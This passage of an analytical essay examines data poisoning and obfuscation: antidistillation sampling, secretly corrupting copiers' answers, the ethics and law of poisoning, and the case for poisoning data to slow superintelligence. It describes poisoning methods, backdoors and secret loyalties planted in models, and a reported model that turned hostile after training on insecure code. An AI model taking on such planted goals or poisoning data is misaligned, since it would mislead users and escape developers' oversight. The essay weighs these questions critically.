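Jiang's copier was also the simplest possible, asking each question once and keeping every reply. A more careful copier could discard many wrong answers by running the programs or checking the sums. On the other hand, Jiang's main results don't include the student's score before copying. The student was already a capable model, and if it had little to learn from the teacher, wrong answers could not have reduced its gains by much.

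Deleting the reasoning damaged the copy's maths far more, but the customers' score of 12.6% is odd, because removing the working from a finished answer should not make the final number less accurate. The deletion may often have removed the number as well, or the scoring program may have failed to find it. If so, the measured harm to customers is too high, and the measured harm to the copy may be too.

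### Answers chosen to teach badly

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, propose a directed perturbation. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. Their method shifts the draw towards tokens that would make a student worse. The chance of drawing a token rises with

log p(token | teacher) / τ + λ × Δ(token)

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is, Δ estimates how much a student's errors would increase after training on that token, and λ sets how much the defender cares about this.

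The defender can't see the copier's student, so the calculation uses a surrogate, called a proxy. Training and testing the proxy separately for every possible token would take far too long, so Savani and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Before answering any questions, calculate which small change to the proxy's parameters would raise its errors fastest.
2. Make a second copy of the proxy and shift its parameters slightly, by a step of size ε, in that direction.
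3. For each possible next token, compare the probabilities that the two versions give it.

The penalty is then

Δ(token) ≈ [log p(token | worse proxy) − log p(token | proxy)] / ε

A token that the worse version favours gets a positive Δ, because training on it pulls a student towards the worse version.

In one test, the teacher kept an accuracy of 70%, while the student that copied its answers performed worse than before. Making the teacher's answers more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model, so the perturbation worked across model families.

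However, accuracy alone understates what customers lose. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that the method often produces ungrammatical reasoning, nonsense tokens and loops of repeated words. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that switches to another language in the middle of an English question and still reaches the right answer. Customers who want only the number may not mind such flaws, but a student who wants to understand a proof will. The flaws may also alert the copier.

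A more basic problem is that the copier can keep training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) spoiled a small teacher model's answers at three strengths, and the teacher lost 10%, 30% and 86% of its accuracy. All three settings made the students worse at first. The students then trained further on problems with checkable answers. Those from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student that had learned from clean answers, and did better than a model that had never copied the teacher. The damage from the strongest setting lasted, but that setting also made the teacher nearly useless to customers.

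Further training weakens the defence because the defender no longer supplies all the data. An accurate checking program gives the student feedback that the teacher's owner can't alter, with a signal index J of 1. The experiments covered only small models and mathematics, and a checker is less help with skills such as writing. Still, Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier defence whose developers had tested it against a copier who trains further.

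That gap also affects a gentler approach, which rewords the teacher's reasoning after it is complete so that the answer stays correct. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that this protects against students with up to 32 billion parameters. Ordinary paraphrasing gave no protection in Jiang's tests, where even with the heaviest rewording the student scored 69.4% in maths, slightly higher than with no defence. Protection may therefore depend heavily on how the reasoning is reworded.

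### What the laboratories do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning and return a summary with the final answer. As far as their public statements show, they don't rely on wrong answers as a defence. Javaheri and colleagues found that a copier can benefit about as much from the summaries as from the full reasoning, once further training is included.

Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make its answers less useful for copying its models but no worse for customers. One possible example is in the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, which the company accidentally published at the end of March 2026. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic confirmed the leak. In the code, the blogger alex000kim (2026) found a setting for having Anthropic's server add definitions of fake tools to the model's instructions, so that a model trained on recorded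 traffic also learns about tools that don't exist. This needn't make any customer's answer wrong. But the code doesn't show how often Anthropic used the setting or whether it harmed any copy.

According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the US agencies that accused the six companies advise AI developers to give suspected copiers shallower reasoning, alternative but correct reasoning, or answers in a different style, without telling them. Developers should, however, tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such change. Jiang's results suggest that changing the style would achieve very little and that withholding reasoning would do more, at least for mathematics.

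### Telling copiers from customers

If a company corrupts 15% of all its answers, an honest customer who asks ten questions has an 80% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Few people would pay for that, so a company that wants to give wrong answers has to identify the copiers first.

Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts and 24,000 that belong to copiers, the number Anthropic reported. Its detector catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers. That means it flags 21,600 copying accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts are innocent. If the provider corrupts answers only for flagged accounts, the share of corrupted answers across all honest customers falls from 15% to 0.15%. But the 10,000 wrongly flagged customers still get wrong answers 15% of the time without knowing it.

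The detector also misses 2,400 copying accounts. Accounts in Anthropic's figures averaged about 670 exchanges each, so the missed accounts would collect about 1.6 million unaltered answers, compared with the 10,000 used to train Jiang's student model. A copier can identify which accounts receive unaltered answers by asking questions it already knows the answers to.

Copiers often buy access through resellers, which makes real detection harder than in this example. Anthropic found one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, so a single account may serve both a copier and ordinary users. Copying shows in the pattern of requests, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from hundreds of accounts. Javaheri and colleagues therefore favour defences that examine many requests together, though they think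 existing ones mostly recognise an attack only after it has happened.

The argument for corrupting a copier's answers rather than closing its account is that a banned copier opens a new account, while one that suspects nothing keeps collecting bad data. This works only if the change is secret, and secrecy also harms customers flagged by mistake, who can't complain about a change they haven't noticed. Openly refusing to answer avoids this problem. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision to stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly defeated one attempt to copy its hacking skills. Honest security researchers lose those answers too, but they know it and can look elsewhere.

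Doubt alone might deter some copiers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes White House adviser Michael Kratsios as writing that companies building on copied answers "should have little confidence" in the resulting models. A large company can test its copy for damage before relying on it. SecureWorld notes that a customer with an unusually heavy workload now has the same reason for doubt. Such a customer usually has fewer ways to check.

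## Who is harmed, and when disruption can be justified

Secretly altered answers can reach honest customers as well as copiers, and most other disruption also puts bystanders at risk. The best-known argument for accepting some of that risk comes from privacy research. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, a co-creator of TrackMeNot, made it in a 2011 article, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, and a 2015 book, *Obfuscation*.

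Obfuscation means producing false, misleading or ambiguous data to frustrate the people collecting it. A 2011 definition, quoted in Howe's *Surveillance Countermeasures*, covers two aims: evading or confusing the collectors, and making their whole collection less reliable and less valuable. Evading a collector protects one person, but making the collection unreliable can harm everyone who depends on it.

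### People who cannot refuse

The argument starts from two disadvantages. Ordinary people can't avoid handing over data, and they can't find out what happens to it afterwards. *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, an extract from Brunton and Nissenbaum's book, follows a city dweller through a normal day. Cameras film her in her building's hallway and at the cash machine, and her phone, travel pass and loyalty card create more records. Avoiding all this would mean giving up many jobs, most credit and much of her social life. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reports that when the journalist Kashmir Hill tried to cut five technology companies out of her life, she spent six miserable weeks struggling with basic tasks, with no noticeable effect on the companies.

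A company can sell the data it holds, lose it in a bankruptcy or hand it to a government, and better tools for analysing it will appear later. Because data is permanent, people have more reason to disguise it, but any disguise is also less likely to last, as with altered photos.

Brunton and Nissenbaum consider the alternatives to obfuscation and find each too burdensome, too slow or too patchy. These are opting out, trusting companies to restrain themselves, waiting for legislation and using stronger privacy technology. They therefore present obfuscation as a "weapon of the weak", a phrase from the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how Malaysian peasants resisted landowners by working slowly and pilfering. Artists who have to post their work to find customers, and can't tell which companies copy it, are in much the same position.

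In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a 2018 review of the book (unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name on copying models), Neil Chilson disputes that the weak gain most. The book's examples include pro-government bots that flooded Russian protesters' hashtags with nonsense in 2011, and car services that placed fake orders with their rivals. Chilson also thinks the case is much stronger against governments than against companies, because the CIA has more power over a suspected terrorist than Netflix has over someone it thinks likes romantic comedies, and because consumers get a great deal in return for the data they give companies.

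These examples undermine the idea that obfuscation naturally favours the weak. They mean that each use needs its own defence, but they don't show that a person with no better protection is wrong to use it. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, another review of the book, calls privacy through obfuscation "second-best" to rules and design that make it safe to hand data over. Brunton and Nissenbaum would largely agree, since they recommend obfuscation for people who can't get anything better.

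### Four objections

After a lecture on TrackMeNot, an audience member said she was troubled by the dishonesty of sending searches that reflected nobody's interests. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that most people would excuse a lie told to resist coercion or prevent serious harm. They consider a legitimate purpose necessary but not sufficient. Wartime radar chaff has a legitimate purpose, but rigging an election does not. Chilson wishes they had asked whether all obfuscation is lying, because shoppers who swap loyalty cards produce genuine but misleading records. It also matters whom the falsehood deceives. A fake search distorts a program's profile of the user, while a false web page can mislead anyone who reads it.

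Critics also say fake searches waste bandwidth and the search company's computing power. Defenders reply that the traffic is tiny compared with video, and that nobody complains of waste when a person types a silly search by hand. Chilson answers that a resource's owner normally decides what counts as wasting it. But search companies invite the public to ask anything, so we can't tell from ownership alone whether a fake search abuses that invitation. The number of fake searches matters more. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that noise heavy enough to disable a system is very hard to justify unless its owner is behaving oppressively.

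The third complaint is free riding. Search is free because advertisers pay to reach users whose interests the company has recorded, so a person who supplies false data benefits from other people's honest data. Brunton and Nissenbaum see no wrong in this if the tool is free to everyone and leaves non-users no worse off. They add that companies set the terms alone and take more data than the service needs, so the companies may be the free riders. Chilson thinks they skipped the usual test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. If every user clicked on every advertisement, advertisers would learn nothing from clicks, and some free services might close. Others might survive by charging users or selling advertisements in another way. Still, the objection is awkward for people who want their protest to spread, because other users stand to lose most if it does.

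Pollution is the most serious of the four. False data can spoil a collection that serves the public, and random errors don't always average out. Suppose 1% of a population has a disease, and 5% of the people in a health survey answer by coin toss. The survey will find a rate of

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%

which is more than three times the truth, and a larger survey would give the same wrong answer. Random clicks may leave the better of two articles in front, but random answers badly distort an estimate of something rare.

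Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that using the word "pollution" assumes the data deserves protection, when the collector has to show that it does. They accept that a public health database may well deserve protection, but they would still ask whether the sacrifice required of the people in it is fair. People who corrupt public data may also hurt their own group. Chilson imagines an entire ethnic group giving misleading answers on census forms, which could distort the policies meant to serve that group.

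Cleaning up poisoned data also takes work, and the company's managers don't do it. Hao (2023) asks whether poisoning might just make more work for content moderators and the people who label training data.

### Who bears the error

Brunton and Nissenbaum think obfuscation is easiest to defend when it spoils only the user's own records, harder when it affects other people's, and hardest when it stops a system from working. That is a sensible starting point, but altering your own data can still affect other people. Nightshade users, for example, alter only their own pictures, but they do it to change what an image generator produces for everyone else. It helps to ask who bears the resulting error, whether they can detect it, and whether anyone can undo it.

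A cloaked portrait usually does well on these questions. If someone uses it to make a fake video or a forgery, the result is a bad fake, which the forger can see and nobody else needs to repair. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes a similar tool, which alters pictures to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or abuse material.

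Face recognition is less straightforward because the harm can fall on a stranger. If the police trust the false match that Fawkes produces, they may arrest someone who had no idea the error existed. The police would bear most of the blame for relying on a single match, but an arrest is harder to undo than an altered photo, which the operator can delete. A tool that produced no match at all would protect the user without this risk.

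Fake advertisement clicks move the cost to a third party more directly. Suppose a small shop pays $1 a click and has a budget of $20 a day. Five clicks from AdNauseam users use up a quarter of that, and once the budget is gone, the shop's advertisement disappears for the rest of the day. The shop can't tell a fake click from a customer who changed their mind. The advertising network can refund clicks it recognises as fake, but a refund doesn't bring back the customers the shop missed. If the network doesn't recognise the clicks as fake, it keeps the shop's money, so the protest earns money for the company it is aimed at.

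*Engineering Privacy and Protest*, by AdNauseam's makers, Howe and Nissenbaum, presents the tool as a case study in where obfuscation is suitable and where it isn't. By the standard in Nissenbaum's book, a user should first check whether something less harmful would do. An ordinary ad blocker also gives the network no clicks to learn from, without charging anyone. AdNauseam offers some extra protection because it also confuses the profile the network already has, but that protection has to be worth the shop's money.

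False medical text on a public page is much worse. A chatbot's search tool might pick up a page that gives ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) describes chatbots repeating one made-up post word for word, and attributes this to their weakness on niche topics. The person harmed would be a patient, who asked because they didn't know the answer and so can't recognise a wrong one. Deleting the page doesn't remove archived copies, correct a model that has already trained on it, or help someone who has taken the dose.

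A single page is unlikely to affect a model through training. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* that measured the effect of replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with false medical text. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, that would be 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. A disruptor who planted that many pages would have no control over who received the wrong advice. Plausible text is more likely to pass the filters, but patients are also more likely to believe it. Readers can recognise an absurd claim, such as a vice president aged 205, as false, which makes it safer for them but less useful as poison.

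Disruption is hardest to defend when it corrupts the readings of a system that controls machinery. Suppose a water plant's controller learns how much chlorine to add from its sensors, and a disruptor makes the sensors read too low. The controller then adds too much, which can make the people who drink the water ill. They can't detect the error early, and the plant's staff may miss it too, because their screens show the same false readings. Restoring the controller from a backup wouldn't reverse an illness. Corrupting the readings could be justified only in an emergency grave enough to justify breaking the machine outright. The decoy motor that Fernandes and colleagues studied avoids this danger, because nothing real depends on its signals.

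### Poisoning as civil disobedience

In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement to feed future chatbots so much bad material that people stop trusting them. Three academics at Monash University in Australia had defended data poisoning that April in an essay republished by Stuff. They argue that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies, with state approval, damage people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

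For Rawls, civil disobedience means breaking the law openly and without violence, as an appeal to the public's sense of justice, and accepting the legal consequences. Protesters should normally have tried lawful methods first. The Monash academics quote his praise without applying these conditions, and poisoning is hard to reconcile with several of them.

The academics compare poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat, but she acted in front of a bus full of people, and the police arrested her. They also mention hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. That sabotage is secret, but a guest discovers the salt at the first sip and the hotel can refill the bowl. A person using a poisoned chatbot has no such warning. The academics admit that this is a significant problem, because people trust AI systems too much and poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. They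 list protecting elections among the possible aims, but false reports of a president's death seem unlikely to serve that aim.

Openness is the hardest condition to meet, because an operator can filter out poison that has been announced. A protester might compromise by publishing their name and reasons but not the addresses of the poisoned pages. That would make them answerable, but nobody could use the information to protect a patient. Publishing the addresses a few months later would let search tools drop the pages, but any model trained on them in the meantime would keep what it had learned.

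Being open about poisoning defeats it only when the aim is to damage the model. Artists who only want companies to leave their work alone still get what they want if companies filter it out.

Few poisoners accept the legal consequences of their actions, as Rawls requires of civil disobedience. People who post under pseudonyms on Reddit, for example, are hiding their identity. In England and Wales this may count against them, because under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, prosecutors should consider how far a suspect went to conceal their identity when deciding whether a prosecution is in the public interest.

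Data poisoning is hard to limit in practice. Unlike a striker, who can go back to work, a poisoner can't recall a page once crawlers have copied it. They also can't choose who is affected, because researchers and small developers use the same public archives as the largest companies.

An act that fails Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience isn't necessarily wrong. People who hid runaway slaves broke the law in secret because openness would have defeated the purpose, and few would condemn them now. But the people they deceived were the slave catchers. Someone who secretly corrupts a learning system's feedback also has to justify the effect on strangers who will read its answers, and calling the act civil disobedience doesn't do that.

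### What the law prohibits

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The main British one is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Neither mentions machine learning. The table lists the offences closest to poisoning.

| | US, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | UK, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer |
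| Harm | Unauthorised damage, meaning any impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems | Impairing a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or hindering access; an attempt that fails is enough |
| State of mind | Intending the damage | Knowing the act is unauthorised, and intending the harm or being reckless about it |
| Longest sentence, first offence | 1 year, or 10 if certain harms follow | 10 years |

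The maximum American sentence rises to ten years for harms such as losses of $5,000 within a year, a threat to public health or safety, or actual or potential interference with someone's medical care. Losses include the cost of investigating and of restoring data, so an AI company could easily spend more than $5,000 on cleaning its data. The company could also sue. Both countries allow a life sentence in the worst cases, such as recklessly causing a death. The British life sentence comes from section 3ZA of the Act, which prosecutors associate with attacks on critical infrastructure, so corrupting a water plant's readings carries by far the greatest legal risk of the four cases.

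A copy of the U.S. Code last checked on 11 November 2026 has the same wording for the American offence, and the official online text of *Computer Misuse Act 1990, Section 3* shows no outstanding amendments. How either provision applies to poisoning is much less certain, but two older cases about floods of messages give some guidance.

In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (2011), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit considered a union that had bombarded a house builder with thousands of calls and emails after a dispute over a sacked worker. The court rejected the claim that the union had accessed the company's computers without authorisation, because the phone lines and email addresses were open to the public. But it allowed the separate claim of damage to go ahead, holding that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces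 the owner's ability to use it. The judges cited the union's call to "fight back" as evidence of intent, and members of a forum devoted to poisoning AI leave much plainer evidence of theirs.

The court decided only that the company had a case worth hearing. Its decision also depended on the volume of messages, and it noted that their content had not caused the injury. A few hundred false votes don't slow a computer down, so a prosecutor would have to argue that they impair the "integrity" of the data or the model. The court's dictionary definition of integrity, an "uncorrupted condition", would support that argument, but the court didn't test it.

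In the British case *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), a 16-year-old who had lost his job used a program to send his former employer an estimated 5 million emails. His lawyer argued that a company with an email server consents to receiving emails. The High Court judges agreed that it normally does, but said this consent doesn't cover emails sent to interrupt the system, just as a householder with a letter box doesn't consent to having it choked with rubbish. One judge suggested considering how the company would have answered if the sender had asked for permission.

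By that test, fake clicks and votes look unauthorised, because no operator would agree to receive data designed to mislead it. But the other judge distinguished messages that overwhelm a server from those the owner merely doesn't want, and thought the owner might have consented to the unwanted ones. Small amounts of poisoned data are meant to mislead but don't overwhelm a server, so the first remark suggests they are unauthorised and the second suggests they might not be. The decision concerned an earlier version of section 3, and it established only that the teenager had a case to answer.

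British law does refer to the reliability of data, which makes it a better fit for poisoning. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a ruling that data becomes unreliable if a computer records it as coming from one person when it came from another. Votes from a hundred fake accounts would probably count as unreliable. A false web page is a less clear case, because an archive that stores the page still has an accurate copy of it.

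### Data sent and data collected

People who submit fake ratings send data to someone else's computer, while people who put false text on their own website wait for a crawler to request it. This may be the most important legal distinction for the poison movement. Neither *Pulte* nor *Lennon* settles whether it matters, because in both cases the sender chose the recipient.

A British website owner is entitled to decide what their own server does, so a prosecutor would have to treat the false page as an act in relation to the AI company's computer. Section 3 would help the prosecutor because an act includes causing someone else's act, and the intent needn't concern any particular computer. The owner would answer that the company sent its crawler uninvited and chose to train on what it found. In the United States, a server that returns a page transmits information. It is less clear that any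 damage is "without authorization" when the company's own machine requested the page, or that one page among hundreds of millions damages anything. But American law also punishes attempts, so failing to cause damage is not a complete defence.

Some poisoning tools show the false text only to crawlers. Human visitors see the real page, which is better for them, but hiding the text is also stronger evidence that the owner meant to mislead a machine. Posting the text on someone else's site is riskier than using one's own. Stuff lists editing Wikipedia among the methods that need no special skill, but a false edit goes directly to a computer run by others, and it misleads Wikipedia's readers whether or not any model trains on it. False text can also be defamatory or fraudulent, and sending false data to an AI company probably breaks its terms of service even where it is not a crime.

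In Britain, people who make these tools also risk prosecution under section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. It makes it an offence, with up to two years in prison, to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for computer misuse. Prosecutors consider whether the maker developed the tool solely to commit an offence and whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes. Glaze, which artists use to protect their own pictures, should be fairly safe on both points. Poison Fountain is more exposed because its makers say they want to damage AI systems, but a conviction would still depend on whether feeding false pages to a crawler is itself an offence.

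## The argument for corrupting training data to hold back dangerous AI

Some people poison training data because they think advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement from the website of one such project, Poison Fountain. Its makers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and they "want to inflict damage" on it in response. A member told *The Register* that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons."

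People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, have worked out a fuller version of the argument. It has four premises:

1. A pause in AI development needs almost every company and country to cooperate, and the campaign for one is failing.
2. Spreading bad data needs no such cooperation. Separate groups can do it, and some already do.
3. Small errors compound over long tasks. A slightly unreliable model still makes a usable chatbot, but it can't work alone through the millions of steps an autonomous superintelligence would have to get right.
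4. Developers can't clean the data in time, or can do so only by giving up much of their text.

If all four are true, poisoning would block the most dangerous systems and leave everyday ones mostly usable. This aim is narrower than the one TechRadar describes, which is to make chatbots too frustrating to trust. Supporters of the argument concede that poisoning could do serious harm and don't call it a good plan, but they say they know of nothing better.

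### What poisoning could do that a pause can't

Governments have not agreed on a pause, though even supporters of data poisoning say the campaign for a pause hasn't failed completely. If it did fail, that would be a reason to look for a substitute, but it wouldn't show that poisoning would work as a substitute.

The Poison Fountain member's reason for giving up on regulation also counts against poisoning. If the technology has already spread worldwide, so have models that anyone can download and text that companies have already archived. A page published today can't affect those models or archives, only later training, so the most that poisoners can realistically hope for is delay. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to make AI safer or to negotiate the pause.

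### Spreading bad data without a plan

Data poisoning can attract a large following. AdNews reported in August 2026 that the Reddit forum behind the false story of Trump's death had 46,000 followers seven months after the forum began. But following a forum takes less effort than writing poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 other Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed a concrete action against AI, such as altering pictures or blocking crawlers. Only 151 of these (4.6%) involved data poisoning.

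Poison Fountain also depends heavily on one developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its forum and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Each new version reaches every participating website at once, so taking part is easy, but the supply would end if the developer quit.

Poisoning is also weaker without coordination. In experiments on collective action, groups could spoil each other's results. A thousand people who invent different facts about different subjects produce something closer to random noise than to a change in a chosen direction. Somebody would have to tell them all what to write. Because operators can read public instructions too, supporters expect the most successful projects to be secret, but a secret project can't recruit 46,000 people.

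Poisoners would also need a lot of text. To supply 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, they would have to get 10 billion tokens, or 10 million pages of 1,000 tokens each, through the filters. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed.

It isn't clear that 0.1% would be enough, or that any one figure would apply to every model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained language models on web text mixed with gibberish or with unexpected switches into French. The effect of a given amount of poison depended on the model's size and how far its training had progressed. The figure of 250 documents applies only to secret triggers, so it doesn't help here.

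### How errors compound, and how checking limits them

The claim about long tasks rests on simple arithmetic. If an agent makes a mistake with probability p at each step, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n steps without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With one mistake in 10,000 steps on average, the chance of making no mistakes is 37% over 10,000 steps and practically zero over a million.

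If poisoned data doubles the error rate per step, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error drops from 37% to 14%, while the chance of completing a ten-step answer without one drops only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Poisoning therefore reduces agents' reliability more than chatbots', at least if the agents never correct their errors.

Even then, the poison would only delay developers. Doubling the error rate halves the length of task that an agent can complete with a given reliability, so an agent that had a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps would now have the same chance of completing 5,000. If developers normally halve the error rate every six months, the poison sets them back six months. To delay them another six months, the poisoners would have to double the error rate again.

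Agents can also check their work. Suppose an agent checks each step after taking it, catches some of its mistakes and redoes those steps correctly. The table shows the chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistake if the mistake rate before checking is the original one in 10,000.

| Mistakes caught | Task of 10,000 steps | Task of a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Practically zero |
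| 90% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

The agent could split a million-step task into stages of 1,000 steps, test the result of each stage rather than every step, and repeat any stage that fails. About 90% of stages would succeed on the first attempt. If the tests were reliable, the whole task would take about 1.1 million steps, only a tenth more than a perfect agent would need.

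These calculations assume that a second attempt can succeed where the first failed, and that the checker doesn't make the same mistake as the agent. Poison could make both assumptions false. A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it at every attempt, and another model trained on the same pages may approve it. If one mistake in ten is like this, the success rate can't rise above 90% for a task of 10,000 steps or 0.005% for a task of a million, however often the agent retries. This is the best case for the supporters' claim, and it requires falsehoods that many models have learned and that matter to the task.

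Checks outside the model would expose many mistakes. A program that calls an invented function fails with an error message, so the agent can look up the right function. Tests can catch reversed logic like that in Poison Fountain's code. OpenAI's Astra also reached an objective in most of its runs despite Tracebit's traps.

Someone who asks a chatbot one medical question usually can't test the answer. Poisoned training data could therefore harm ordinary users more than a well-checked agent, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

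Direct evidence on agents is only beginning to appear. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data looked at what chatbots write. It examines whether such data can make an agent take a harmful action even after the later training that turns a model into an agent. But the paper studies a planted behaviour, and the argument about compounding depends on agents making more mistakes in general.

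### Whether developers can clean the data in time

Graf and colleagues give some support to the claim that developers can't get rid of the poison, noting that web-scale datasets are the hardest to vet and that removing the effects of poison may require retraining a model from scratch. The published filters check a text's form instead of whether it is true, and poisoners have found routes other than web pages. Zhang and colleagues mention Slopinator, a tool that packages poisoned code as software projects and uploads them to GitHub, where AI developers collect training code.

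Poisoners disagree about how much poisoned data gets past the filters. In 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the output of poisoning tools, posters in 11 said it passes the filters and posters in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

Developers don't have to judge every page, however, because they can choose their sources. Text archived before 2025 contains nothing from Poison Fountain or Nepenthes. Supporters reply that using only old text limits the amount available, and that a poisoner can put a false date on a page. A false date might fool a developer who relies on what the page says, but an archive separately records when it fetched the page. When Zhang and colleagues found a Nepenthes page in FineWeb, its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. Losing recent text is a real drawback, since a model trained without it doesn't know about new events or software.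 Retrieval can fill some of the gap, but poisoners can also plant text in the pages a model retrieves.

Developers still rely on the web, but they also have other sources. In 2025 Anthropic listed the training data for its Claude 4 models as public internet text, data from other companies and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to this use, and synthetic data generated by its own models. That year, Alibaba also reported using earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens for Qwen3. Synthetic text can repeat the mistakes of the model that generated it, but developers can use a model that predates the poison and check the text before training on it.

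Training on tasks with checkable answers is a bigger problem for the argument. Someone who poisons web pages can't alter the test results, so a model trained with accurate tests can unlearn bad habits it learned from faulty web code. This works only for mistakes that the tests detect, and it helps much less with subjects such as history, medicine or ethics.

This is a problem for people who want to prevent superintelligence, because the work they most want to slow is AI research, which consists largely of programming and experiments with measurable results. The effects of poisoned data would probably last longer in a model's knowledge of medicine than in its ability to build a better model.

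### What poison could do to alignment

Supporters of poisoning admit that it could make alignment harder, meaning it could be harder to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Models learn what people value partly from what people write, and false text makes that record less accurate. A powerful AI that misunderstood what people want might cause enormous suffering. Models might also learn to ignore sincere messages from people if they are trained on thousands of fake ones. Even if a model behaved well, people would have less reason to trust it, because its training data might be corrupt.

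The developers' tests could make this worse. A developer who sees a model's programming score fall will look for the cause and fix it, but poison that lowers no score is more likely to stay. So cleaning tends to restore the model's abilities and leave damage that the tests miss, including damage to its values, which are much harder to measure. For example, one user's votes trained a chatbot to write insecure code, and a general test didn't detect the change.

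Faulty code might even affect a model's values. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a chatbot that researchers had trained on insecure code, expecting it to be bad at programming. When one of them asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied, "Humans should be enslaved by AI." The researchers had trained an existing model on a concentrated set of such code, so the result doesn't show that bugs scattered across the web would do the same. But it does show that bad code, which Poison Fountain produces, can affect more than a model's coding ability.

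TurnTrout's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* raises a related worry that ordinary writing about hostile AI might teach models to be hostile. But TurnTrout doesn't ask pessimists to stop posting, and doubts that their silence would make a difference among trillions of tokens. The same doubt applies to a few thousand poisoned pages. A supporter of poisoning can't easily argue that there are enough of these pages to stop superintelligence but too few to affect its values.

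A more deliberate attacker could do much worse. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers data that gives a model a secret loyalty, such as a hidden goal of advancing one person's interests. Once AI does most AI research, such a model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Forethought thinks testers could probably detect a secret loyalty in today's models just by questioning them, but that this may change as models get better at hiding things. It recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything they train on, so they can filter the data before training and use it to guide audits afterwards.

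Poison Fountain's makers aren't attempting anything like this. Still, large amounts of strange data from protesters could make a real attacker somewhat harder to find, because investigators would have many more false leads to follow.

Supporters can answer that no superintelligence is safer than a badly aligned one, so it is worth accepting some damage to alignment in return for a lower chance that anyone builds it. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the size of each effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, and a 30% chance that it is misaligned if they do. The overall risk is

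80% × 30% = 24%

If poisoning lowers the chance that anyone builds superintelligence to 76% but raises the chance that it is misaligned to 33%, the overall risk rises to 25%. Poisoning reduces the risk only if it lowers the first chance by a larger proportion than it raises the second. These numbers are invented, but the evidence on filters and checkable tasks gives some reason to expect that poisoning would have only a small effect on whether anyone builds superintelligence. Its effect on alignment is much less certain.

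### Acting alone, and who falls behind

Poisoning needs nobody's permission, so the most optimistic group can decide for everyone. Suppose 50 groups consider releasing a poison that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. Supporters accept that it applies to their plan, and that the majority couldn't stop the poisoning even if it thought the plan was bad. They reply that people are already spreading bad data, so a public discussion could at least steer them towards less harmful kinds. But the less harmful kinds, such as obviously absurd stories, are also less effective at corrupting a model's training, and a group that wants to do serious damage has no reason to follow the advice.

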